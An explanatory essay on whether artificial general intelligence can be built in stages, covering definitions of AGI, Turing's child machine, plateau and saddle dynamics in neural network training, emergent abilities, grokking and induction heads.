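# Can artificial general intelligence be built in stages? Incremental and developmental construction under nonlinear training

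## What does it mean to build general intelligence in stages?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches people across the broad range of cognitive tasks, including learning new ones. Building it in stages means reaching it through a series of less capable systems. A trainer teaches a neural network, the kind of learning program behind nearly all current AI, something simple and then something harder that draws on it, perhaps enlarging the network along the way, until the system is general. Schools and much of engineering work in roughly this way, but it is harder with neural networks because their training is nonlinear. Progress can stall for a long time and then come suddenly, and learning something new can damage what the network learned earlier. Whether general intelligence can be built this way is a question for mathematics and experiment, but the answer depends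 first on what "general" means.

### The target

The definition above follows *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which takes as its reference point a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. The paper sorts these capabilities into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (of speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that use the building blocks together.

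Other definitions differ over which tasks count and whether the machine must already do them or only be able to learn them. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, show both differences in a survey of the best-known definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and leave out economic value and physical skill. The Levels of AGI, an earlier Google DeepMind scheme summarized in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), includes learning new skills among the things a general system does.

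The clause about learning matters most for staged construction. A thousand separate projects could in principle produce a machine that performs a fixed list of a thousand tasks, but nobody can prepare in that way for a task that is not on the list.

The pass mark matters too. Hendrycks and colleagues weight ten cognitive domains equally and add up the scores, and on that reckoning GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, reached 57 per cent with nothing at all for long-term memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to letting strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, and replaces the sum with a family of averages governed by an exponent *p*:

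M_p = ((x₁^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of *p* penalize imbalance more heavily. As *p* approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any of the ten domains scores zero. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-5, but the arithmetic still matters for anyone trying to build general intelligence by adding abilities, because the ordinary average can rise for years while one missing ability keeps the system from being general.

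Some critics reject humans as the standard for general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is itself specialized. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, plays poorly compared with an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people's actual time and memory limit them to a tiny fraction of possible problems. This dispute is largely about terminology. If the critics are right, the target is a wide human range of abilities and should have a more modest name, but it is just as hard to reach. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises a harder objection, that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people vary and no canonical set of tasks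 exists. Burnell and colleagues address the variation among people by proposing a baseline drawn from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, but the choice of tasks remains a matter of judgement.

The looseness has practical effects. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same after the company released GPT-6 Astra. Neither man named a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, adds that many people now confuse generality with superhuman performance, although a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and entirely narrow.

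### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula. It takes in numbers that encode a text or an image, passes them through layers of simple units, and produces an answer. What the formula computes depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a model that predicts text, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

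Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each weight, *Deep learning* explains, the algorithm calculates how much the error would rise or fall if that weight increased by a tiny amount, and it then shifts all the weights a little in the opposite direction to the rise. In symbols,

w_new = w − η ∇L(w)

where *w* stands for all the weights together, *L* for the loss, ∇*L* (the gradient) for the list of those calculated slopes, and *η* for the size of the step. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in *Deep learning*, picture the loss as a hilly landscape over all possible settings of the weights, with each step going down the steepest slope. In practice the trainer estimates the slope from a handful of examples, takes the step, and repeats the process with the next handful.

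The landscape picture shows that training is local, because each step uses only the slope at the current point. A far better setting of the weights may lie beyond the next ridge, but it will not influence where training goes.

### Three kinds of stage

A trainer can impose stages by arranging the data in a particular order or by running successive rounds of training with different aims. Developers of current language models use successive rounds. According to Drechsler and Plump's *Formal Raising* (2026), a model acquires broad capabilities in pre-training, and fine-tuning later shapes its behaviour. They contrast this with "model raising", a proposal by Aydin and colleagues to put moral values into the data from the start and to present the data in a scaffolded order.

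Stages also arise without anyone planning them. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) studies transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, some trained on ordinary text and others on an artificial regression task. The researchers tracked degeneracy, which is the extent to which some changes to the weights leave the loss unaffected, and divided training into periods based on how it changed. Most of these periods coincided with recognizable shifts in the network's internal structure and behaviour. This is good reason to think the divisions are real, though the researchers call the link between degeneracy and development preliminary.

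A builder can also make a stage by adding parts to the network, such as more units, more layers or a separate memory. These parts can change what the network is able to compute, whereas extra data changes what it has learned.

These kinds of stage can coincide, since a builder may enlarge a network and change its data at the same time. Still, we can learn little about one kind from evidence about another. For example, networks pass through periods during training without anyone planning them, but this does not show that presenting training material in a chosen order will help.

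### Four meanings of "nonlinear"

People who call training nonlinear may have any of four things in mind, and arguments about AGI often slide between them.

The mildest claim is that progress curves are not straight, which is true of almost any learner. For example, a model might have one weight and an error that grows with the square of that weight's distance from the right value. Gradient descent closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap at every step, so the model improves quickly at first and slowly afterwards. Mathematicians still call this system linear because the step size is proportional to the gap. A curved progress plot alone is therefore weak evidence of nonlinear training dynamics.

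In the stricter sense, training dynamics are nonlinear when the effect of a training step depends on the current weights in a more complicated way than that. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, its output is the product *ab*, the right answer is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − *ab*)². Gradient descent then changes *a* in proportion to (1 − *ab*)*b*, which is about 0.01 when both weights are 0.01 and 0.375 when both are 0.5. A step with the same learning rate therefore moves the weight more than 37 times as far in the second case, although the first starts further from the right answer.

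Training is also sensitive to order. Each lesson changes the weights that earlier lessons left behind, so teaching A and then B may produce a different result from teaching B and then A. This sensitivity is harmful when it leads to forgetting. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) notes that contemporary systems trained on a sequence of tasks typically lose the earlier ones as they learn the later ones, and that the known remedies are partial. Forgetting can happen even with a single weight, since one trained to equal 1 and then to equal −1 retains nothing of the first lesson.

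Lastly, the word may refer to parts that interact, which makes their joint behaviour hard to predict from the parts alone. In the two-weight example, the effect of changing *a* depends on *b*, and raising *a* does nothing while *b* is zero. Burnell and colleagues observe that cognitive faculties also overlap and build on one another, so their tests cover composite faculties as well as the basic ones. Interaction can help or hinder a builder, because two parts may interfere with each other or may do together what neither does alone.

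### Turing's child machine

The proposal to build machine intelligence in stages is about as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and in the last section asked how to program a machine to play it well. He thought a billion binary digits of storage would probably suffice. He estimated that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and thought a quicker method was desirable because, at that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job only if none of their work had to be discarded.

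Turing therefore considered how an adult mind reaches its state, and named three components: the initial state at birth, education, and experience other than education. He proposed programming only the initial state and letting teaching produce the adult mind. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, the program is short and most of the work falls to the teacher, whose task he expected to be about as large as teaching a human child. But if a newborn's brain already contains a great deal of intricate mechanism, the child program may be nearly as hard to write as the adult one.

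Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, since an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a mutation to fix it. The structure changes from one machine to the next, and Turing did not discuss enlarging a machine partway through its teaching.

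Turing argued that rewards and punishments can be only part of teaching a machine, because a pupil with no other source of information learns no more than the number of rewards and punishments can convey. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would take many blows to learn it. The machine therefore needs other channels, such as a language in which to receive orders. Turing also said that the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside the machine, which Drechsler and Plump see as anticipating a central difficulty of modern deep learning.

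Turing also did not assume that a mind must respond in proportion to what it receives. He compared most minds to an atomic pile below critical size, where the disturbance from each incoming neutron dies away, and asked whether a machine could be "supercritical", so that one idea would set off a train of others. He offered this as an analogy and did not claim it was an argument. His experimental evidence was also slight. He had taught one child machine a few things, but by a method he considered too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

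Turing did not settle how the child machine should be built or taught. It might be as simple as possible, or it might have a complete system of logical inference built in. Teaching might begin with something abstract like chess, or with good sense organs and spoken English, as developmental robotics later tried. "I do not know what the right answer is," he wrote, and recommended trying both. A neural network also differs from the notebook in his comparison, because it stores its lessons in shared weights, so a new lesson can alter earlier ones in a way that writing on a fresh page does not. Turing remarked in passing that a machine can unlearn what it has learned, but he did not say how a teacher might prevent this.

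### Four conditions

Turing's plan and its successors depend on four conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold. A critic who claims that staged construction is impossible must show that no training method could satisfy all four, because one method's failure counts only against that method. Suppose, for example, that a trainer wants to teach a network long multiplication by first teaching it addition and single-digit multiplication.

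1. Intermediate steps must exist. Between a system without the ability and a system with it, there must be others that have part of it and are better for having it. Single-digit multiplication is such a step. The condition fails for any ability that is worthless until it is complete.

2. Training must reach them. A suitable setting of the weights may exist while gradient descent, from where the network now stands, never arrives at it or takes impossibly long. The test is whether an actual procedure gets there with an affordable amount of data and computing.

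3. Earlier gains must survive. After its lessons in multiplication the network must still be able to add, and the trainer finds out by examining the old skills again after every new stage. The capacity to learn must survive as well: a network that kept all its skills and could acquire no more would fall short of AGI by definition.

4. The gains must combine into general ability. A network might pass separate examinations in addition and single-digit multiplication and still fail to use the two together in one long calculation. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* counts the combining of known concepts into new structures among the things that any plausible AGI presupposes. The fair test is a task that appeared in no stage of training and needs several of the gains at once, and for general intelligence the system must pass such tests across the whole range of human faculties, far beyond arithmetic.

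## Why does training by small steps produce sudden changes?

Gradient descent changes the weights only slightly at each step, yet the loss often stays almost level for thousands of steps and then falls quickly. These drops can occur without a sudden cause, even in a model with two weights, which is simple enough to solve by hand.

### Two weights

Take the model with weights *a* and *b* that illustrated nonlinear training earlier, and give it an input *x*, so that its output is *abx*. The right answer is *sx*, where *s* is the strength of the target. For inputs whose squares average 1, the loss is ½(*s* − *ab*)². When the steps are very small, gradient descent follows the equations

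da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

where *t* is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved them exactly. As before, neither weight can move fast while both are small.

If *a* and *b* start equal, they stay equal. Their product *u* = *ab*, which is all that matters for the output, then changes at the rate *a*(d*b*/d*t*) + *b*(d*a*/d*t*) = (*a*² + *b*²)(*s* − *u*). Since *a*² and *b*² both equal *u*, this comes to

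du/dt = 2u(s − u)

In a model with one weight, the speed of learning would depend only on the remaining gap, (*s* − *u*). The extra factor *u* makes it also depend on how much the model has already learned. Learning is fastest when *u* is halfway to the target, then slows again as the gap shrinks.

Solving the equation from a starting value *u*₀ gives

u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

which is an S-shaped curve. The flat stretch at the beginning is the plateau. During it *u* grows by a nearly constant percentage at each step, like money at compound interest. It needs about nine doublings to get from 0.001 to a half, and the first of them adds only 0.001 while the last adds about a quarter. A smaller start makes the contrast greater. With *s* = 1 and *u*₀ = 0.001, the product reaches a half at about *t* = 3.45. A start a thousand times smaller doubles that wait, but the climb from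 10 to 90 per cent of the target still takes about 2.2 units of time.

If both weights are exactly zero, training never changes them, although the loss would fall if they grew together. This is a saddle point, where the loss is flat to first order but can still fall in some direction. A model that starts with small weights starts near a saddle point, and the plateau is the time it takes to move away from it.

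### Two features

Now suppose the model has two features to learn, each with its own pair of weights, one of strength 4 and the other of strength 1. Both products start at 0.001. Setting *u* = *s*/2 in the solution gives the time at which a feature reaches half its strength:

t_half = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s

For strength 4 this is ln(3999)/8, or about 1.04, and for strength 1 it is ln(999)/2, or about 3.45. With a step size of 0.001, those times correspond to roughly 1,040 and 3,450 steps. The whole course of training looks like this:

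| Time *t* | Share of strong feature (*s* = 4) | Share of weak feature (*s* = 1) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 8.3 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 100% | 5% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 0.03 |

The loss falls sharply between *t* = 0.5 and *t* = 1.5, barely changes until *t* = 2, and then falls again. This would look like two stages to an observer, even though the trainer changed nothing during the run.

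The stronger feature comes first because its growth compounds faster. While both products are tiny, they grow at rates of 2*s*, which is 8 for the strong one and 2 for the weak one. By *t* = 1, the strong product is more than 200 times as large as the weak one. In a model with a single weight per feature, starting from zero, both features would reach half strength at *t* = 0.69, regardless of their strengths. The separation in time therefore comes from multiplying weights together, as networks with more than one layer do.

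The weak feature comes after the strong one but does not depend on it. Without the strong feature, the weak one would still reach half strength at 3.45.

### Many features, and how children sort the world

The same calculation applies to a linear network with any number of features. A deep linear network only multiplies its input by one table of weights after another. A single table could compute the same result, but the deep network learns differently, and *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) recommends such networks as a tractable model of how depth affects learning.

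Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, applied the calculation to a network that learns which properties belong to which things, such as that a canary can fly. The singular value decomposition splits the table of things and properties into independent patterns. Each pattern links a group of things with a group of properties, and its singular value measures the strength of that link. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the initial weights are small, the network learns each pattern along the two-weight curve, with the pattern's singular value in place of *s*.

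A small example, adapted from theirs, has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. The pattern common to all four has strength √7 (about 2.65), the distinction between animals and plants has strength √3 (about 1.73), and the distinctions between bird and fish and between tree and flower each have strength 1. Starting from 0.001, the network half-learns the common pattern at about *t* = 1.5, the distinction between animals and plants at about 2.2, and the other two distinctions at about 3.5.

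During training, the network temporarily makes an error that is not in its training data, partly predicting that a salmon can fly. This prediction is a sum of contributions from the patterns. In the finished network, the common pattern contributes ¼, the animal pattern another ¼, and the bird-and-fish pattern −½, so the total is correctly zero. But the network learns the negative contribution last, so the prediction rises to about 0.38 before falling to zero. Saxe and colleagues prove that a single-layer network never makes this kind of error, because it learns all its patterns together.

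They connect these results to findings about children. Children generally learn broad categories before fine ones, and long periods with little change can end in an abrupt reorganization. In between, they may hold false beliefs they cannot have learned from experience, such as that worms have bones. The network reproduces all of this qualitatively, with one learning rule and unchanging data. This shows that development can happen in stages without a staged programme in either the teaching or the learner, but it is much weaker evidence that children's brains learn this way. The order also depends on the data. Broad distinctions come first because they account for more of the properties when the data are structured like a family tree.

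Waiting longer does not rescue every pattern. Saxe and colleagues also hid categories in random noise and found a threshold. They define the coherence of a category as

C = SNR × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

where the category has *K_o* of the *N_o* objects and *K_f* of the *N_f* features, and SNR (the signal-to-noise ratio) measures how much more often those features occur inside the category than outside it. If *C* is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category at all. With 1,000 objects, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 objects and 40 features has a coherence of about 1.26 and passes, while one of 30 and 30 has about 0.71 and fails.

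### From saddle to saddle

Practical networks are not linear, because their units bend or gate the signals that pass through them. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains the plateaus more generally, for networks whose layers add up the contributions of interchangeable units.

Zhang and colleagues begin with a narrow network, such as one with a single hidden unit, that has trained until it can improve no further, so all its slopes are zero. Suppose a second unit is added whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. The output doesn't change, so the old unit's slopes stay zero. The new unit's slopes are also zero, because changing its incoming weights has no effect while its outgoing weights are zero, and vice versa. The wider network is therefore at rest too. But it could usually do better if the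 new unit's incoming and outgoing weights grew together, so the resting point has become a saddle, for the same reason as the point *a* = *b* = 0 in the two-weight model. Copying an existing unit and dividing its outgoing weight between the copies has the same effect. By repeating such steps, Zhang and colleagues show that every resting point of a narrow network reappears in all wider networks of the same design. Under mild conditions these points are saddles, though in some networks training may be unable to leave them.

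A second result concerns how training moves from one saddle to the next. Two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical and act as one unit. A unit with zero weights stays at zero. A wide network in such a state therefore behaves like a narrower one. When training leaves a saddle along a path close to such states, the network starts using one or a few new units, improves as far as it can with them, and slows down near the next saddle. These saddle-to-saddle dynamics produce a simplicity bias, meaning that the network tends to learn simple solutions before complex ones.

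"Simple" here means that the network could do the job with few units, and what that amounts to depends on the design:

- In a linear network, simplicity is low rank, which means that the output depends on few independent directions in the input.
- In a ReLU network, whose units pass on positive signals and block negative ones, the output consists of straight pieces, and a simple solution has few kinks between them.
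- A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors (kernels) across an image, and its simple solutions need few kernels.
- In an attention network, the basis of today's language models, a simple solution needs few attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input influence one another.

These kinds of simplicity all differ from what a teacher means by simple. A lesson that looks easy to a person may need many kinks or heads, and a network may learn it late.

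### What sets the length of a plateau

Zhang and colleagues find that plateaus have two different sources. In linear networks they come from the data, because patterns of unequal strength grow at unequal rates. In networks whose units respond to the square of their weights, such as a simplified form of attention, they come from chance differences among the initial weights. A unit that starts slightly ahead increases its lead, as the equation d*v*/d*t* = *v*² illustrates. If one unit starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001, the first reaches 1 at *t* = 499, when the second is still only about 0.002.

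The two sources lead to different predictions, and simulations matched them. When the patterns in the data were made equally strong, a linear network lost every plateau but the first, while a simplified attention network kept its plateaus, though they were shorter. Adding heads also shortened the attention network's plateaus, because more random starting values leave smaller gaps between neighbouring values. Widening the linear network changed little. The conference version, published under the same title (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026), adds that stages caused by the data produce low-rank weights, while stages caused by the initial values produce sparse weights, most of them near zero.

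Larger initial weights shorten plateaus in both cases, and an earlier round of training can provide them. In their 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues analysed a procedure that first trains a network to reproduce its inputs and then trains it on the real task. The first round leaves the weights well away from zero, so the second avoids most of the plateau. This works only if the main directions of variation in the inputs match the directions that matter for the task. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the match was close enough that a five-layer linear network learned faster even after counting the time spent on the first round. This is a small but direct example of one stage of training helping another, and a trainer can check in advance whether the inputs and task match.

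### How far the picture extends

The stages depend on small initial weights. When a network starts with large random weights, its weights may stay close to where they began, and the loss then falls smoothly. A trainer can therefore largely choose whether the stages appear.

Less has been proved about deeper and less linear networks. Zhang and colleagues establish their saddles and routes for deep networks, but they analyse the course of training only in networks with two layers. They also say that networks built on the tanh function, a smooth S-shaped response, probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) proves that the fastest way out of the first saddle has nearly rank-one weights in the deeper layers, but only conjectures that a sequence of further saddles follows. *Learning Neural Networks by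 Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) says that proving saddle-to-saddle dynamics for the whole of training "remains an open problem", especially in deeper networks. In its experiments, deep networks did go from one saddle to another, activating new groups of neurons each time.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) examines the first plateau in training, when a network is near its first saddle. It considers networks with smooth units in which the first *r* layers start with weights of size *ε* and the others start at ordinary size. The time to leave the saddle does not depend on *ε* when *r* is 1. It grows like log(1/*ε*) when *r* is 2, and like 1/*ε* raised to the power *r* − 2 when *r* is 3 or more. For *ε* = 0.001, ignoring constant factors, the escape takes about 7 units of time with two small layers, 1,000 with three and a million with four.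 Total depth affects only the constants. Rawal and DeWeese checked the law for *r* from 1 to 6 by fitting one constant at a single value of *ε* and predicting the rest, and found close agreement.

The result also qualifies the idea that networks learn one feature at a time. If the network outputs a single number, it learns several features of the target together, in fixed proportions, as it leaves the first saddle. This fits the earlier theory, since a network with small weights is nearly linear, and a linear network with one output has only one direction to learn. The law also applies only if the target has some simple correlation with the inputs from the beginning. Targets without one can be much harder to start learning. One measure of this difficulty is leap complexity, the largest number of new input variables a learner must discover at once.

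Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, find that during a plateau the network turns its weights towards the right directions while the loss stays at its initial value. The patterns grow and the loss falls only after a time proportional to the logarithm of 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* sets the size of the initial weights, and the strongest patterns grow first. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that training has stopped working. When the network and the number of patterns grow without limit, the patterns' strengths lie so close together that the separate drops in loss merge into a continuous decline, though the order from strong to weak remains. A smooth loss curve in a very large model may therefore be the sum of many small transitions, which complicates the question of whether language models gain abilities suddenly.

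Noise is another reason to doubt that the theory applies to large networks. The theory mostly assumes infinitely small steps and exact slopes, whereas the slopes in practical training are noisy estimates. Rawal and DeWeese review earlier work which found that such noise can speed up escape from a saddle, but under conditions that the starting saddle of a deep network may not meet. It is therefore uncertain how closely large language models approach these saddles. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* found recognizable stages in networks trained on ordinary text, but this does not show that saddles caused them.

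Even with these limits, the theory shows that nonlinear training is compatible with an orderly build-up. In the linear networks, the nonlinearity of training creates the order, and without it the network would learn every pattern at the same time. Useful intermediate states exist there, gradient descent reaches them without a teacher's help, and the network keeps its early patterns while it learns later ones. But the conditions are favourable, because the same data continue to arrive throughout training and the patterns do not compete. A builder who changes the data from one stage to the next can no longer count on the network keeping its early patterns.

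## Do large models gain abilities suddenly?

A language model's loss falls smoothly and predictably as the model grows, but its score on a particular task sometimes stays near chance and then rises sharply. Researchers report such jumps both between finished models of different sizes, each trained separately, and between checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved during a single training run. A jump of one kind does not imply a jump of the other.

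### Jumps between model sizes

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They plotted test scores against the computing used to train each model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). On a test of short sums and products, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computing, then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOPs, in a model with 13 billion parameters, or weights. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump, but only at 10²³ FLOPs.

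A model's failure can also mislead researchers about what needs to change. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times as much computation for training.

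Wei and colleagues thought these thresholds could change. Better training data, for example, might let a smaller model gain an ability. They also noted that a test that accepts only perfect answers can hide gradual gains. On six tasks that showed jumps, the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models whose scores were near chance.

### The scoring objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps result from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens (words or pieces of words) long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

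| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising the accuracy on each part from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors but lifts the all-or-nothing score only to 11 per cent. A further rise to 0.99 removes fewer than two errors and takes the score to 90 per cent. A short test makes the gain look even more sudden, because a model with a success rate of one in a thousand will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

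Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They acknowledge that treating errors as independent is a simplification, but the measured scores followed the predicted pattern fairly well. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities.

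Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, even though the answer is a single letter. The model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability, and none otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general form, in which an underlying score *z* = *a* log *s* + *b* rises gradually with model size *s*, but the reported result is a step because the test records only whether *z* has passed a threshold.

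The objection mostly supports building in stages, because it means that partly competent models exist between failure and success, even though the usual score doesn't show them. The jump still matters. A user who needs a correct sum gets little from one with two wrong digits, and a dangerous procedure may work only when every step is right.

### Jumps that remain under other scores

Some jumps in ability still appear when the measure is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored checkpoints on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, using two measures other than accuracy. One was the probability that the model gave to the right option. The other was the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, which is 0.75 when four options are given equal probability. Like accuracy,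 both stayed flat until the model's loss on its general training text fell below a certain level, and then improved.

Schaeffer and colleagues had found that LaMDA's jumps on several BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the same Brier score. The two results are compatible because they concern different models and tasks. Together, they mean that researchers have to determine task by task whether a jump comes from the scoring.

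A network's design can also create a real threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Layers come in whole numbers, so adding one can make a previously impossible task possible, even if answers are scored with partial credit. The paper offers this as a possible explanation of emergence in language models. It shows this only for a task designed to require depth, and we don't yet know how many everyday abilities resemble that task.

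### Grokking

The clearest delayed jump within a single run comes from small networks that learn arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, which is division on a clock with 97 hours. The network saw the answers to half of the 9,312 possible questions and learned to answer those almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of success on the other half until step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to answer nearly all of them. Power and colleagues named this late generalization grokking.

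The scoring objection does not explain the delay. Each answer is a single token, so errors cannot compound. The loss on the unseen questions, a continuous measure, also improved late, after getting worse between about step 100 and step 100,000.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. Another task was to combine rearrangements of five objects. When the network had roughly a quarter to a third of the table, it needed 40 to 50 per cent more steps for each percentage point of data that the researchers removed. With plenty of data, performance on seen and unseen questions rose more or less together.

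Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the wait. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and then took the finished network apart to find its method. The network represents each number as a rotation. To add *a* and *b* it combines their rotations, and it then gives each candidate answer *c* a score made up of terms of the form

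cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. One term would separate neighbouring answers poorly, so the network adds up five, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers on either side score about −2. Removing these five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

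Once they knew the method, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. One of their measures, restricted loss, is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept, which shows how well the unfinished method works alone. Another, excluded loss, is the loss on the training questions when those frequencies are removed. A network that has memorized the answers hardly depends on the five frequencies, so excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the method.

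These measures divide the run into three periods. The network memorized its training questions in the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, its ordinary losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, because the general rotation method was growing alongside the memorized answers. The loss on unseen questions dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the rotation method was already in place and the network was losing what it had memorized.

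Weight decay, a rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, made training favour the rotation method long before the method helped on unseen questions. The method fits the training questions with smaller weights than memorization does, so the network could move towards it while its score on unseen questions stayed flat. Intermediate steps towards an ability must therefore exist and also lower the quantity that training minimizes, which need not be the test score the trainer is watching.

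Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or a similar restraint, although Power and colleagues' division network grokked without weight decay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced the delay to the size of the weights. Many weight sizes allow a low training loss, but only a middle range gives a low loss on unseen data, and a network that starts outside this range may take a long time to reach it. They produced grokking in networks that learned from images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks that learned arithmetic. The delay therefore depends partly on how the trainer sets up the run.

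### Induction heads

Language models trained on ordinary text go through an abrupt change too. After reading "Mrs Dursley" several times, a person who sees "Mrs" again expects "Dursley". A transformer can make the same prediction with two attention heads in successive layers. The first records which token came before each token. The second, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. This works even for pairs of tokens that never appeared together in the network's training data.

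*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 transformers over the course of training. It measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A gap of 0.4 means that, on average, the model gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th token. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump.

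After this change, the advantage stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training, and it was about the same in models of very different sizes. Measured this way, in-context learning appears suddenly during training, but the only jump between models is between those with one layer, which cannot form an induction head, and those with two or more.

Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning could appear together because of a common cause, such as the network learning to make its layers work together. Olsson and colleagues tested this by altering the design so that a single layer could form induction heads. One-layer models then went through the same change, and deeper models went through it earlier than before. When the researchers disabled the induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. For large models they had only correlations, from as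 few as 15 checkpoints.

Later work adds some causal evidence for larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled induction heads in models predicting artificial sequences. Performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and dropped substantially but stayed above chance in one with 3 billion. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. The experiment shows that these finished models rely on induction heads for this task, but not how suddenly the heads formed.

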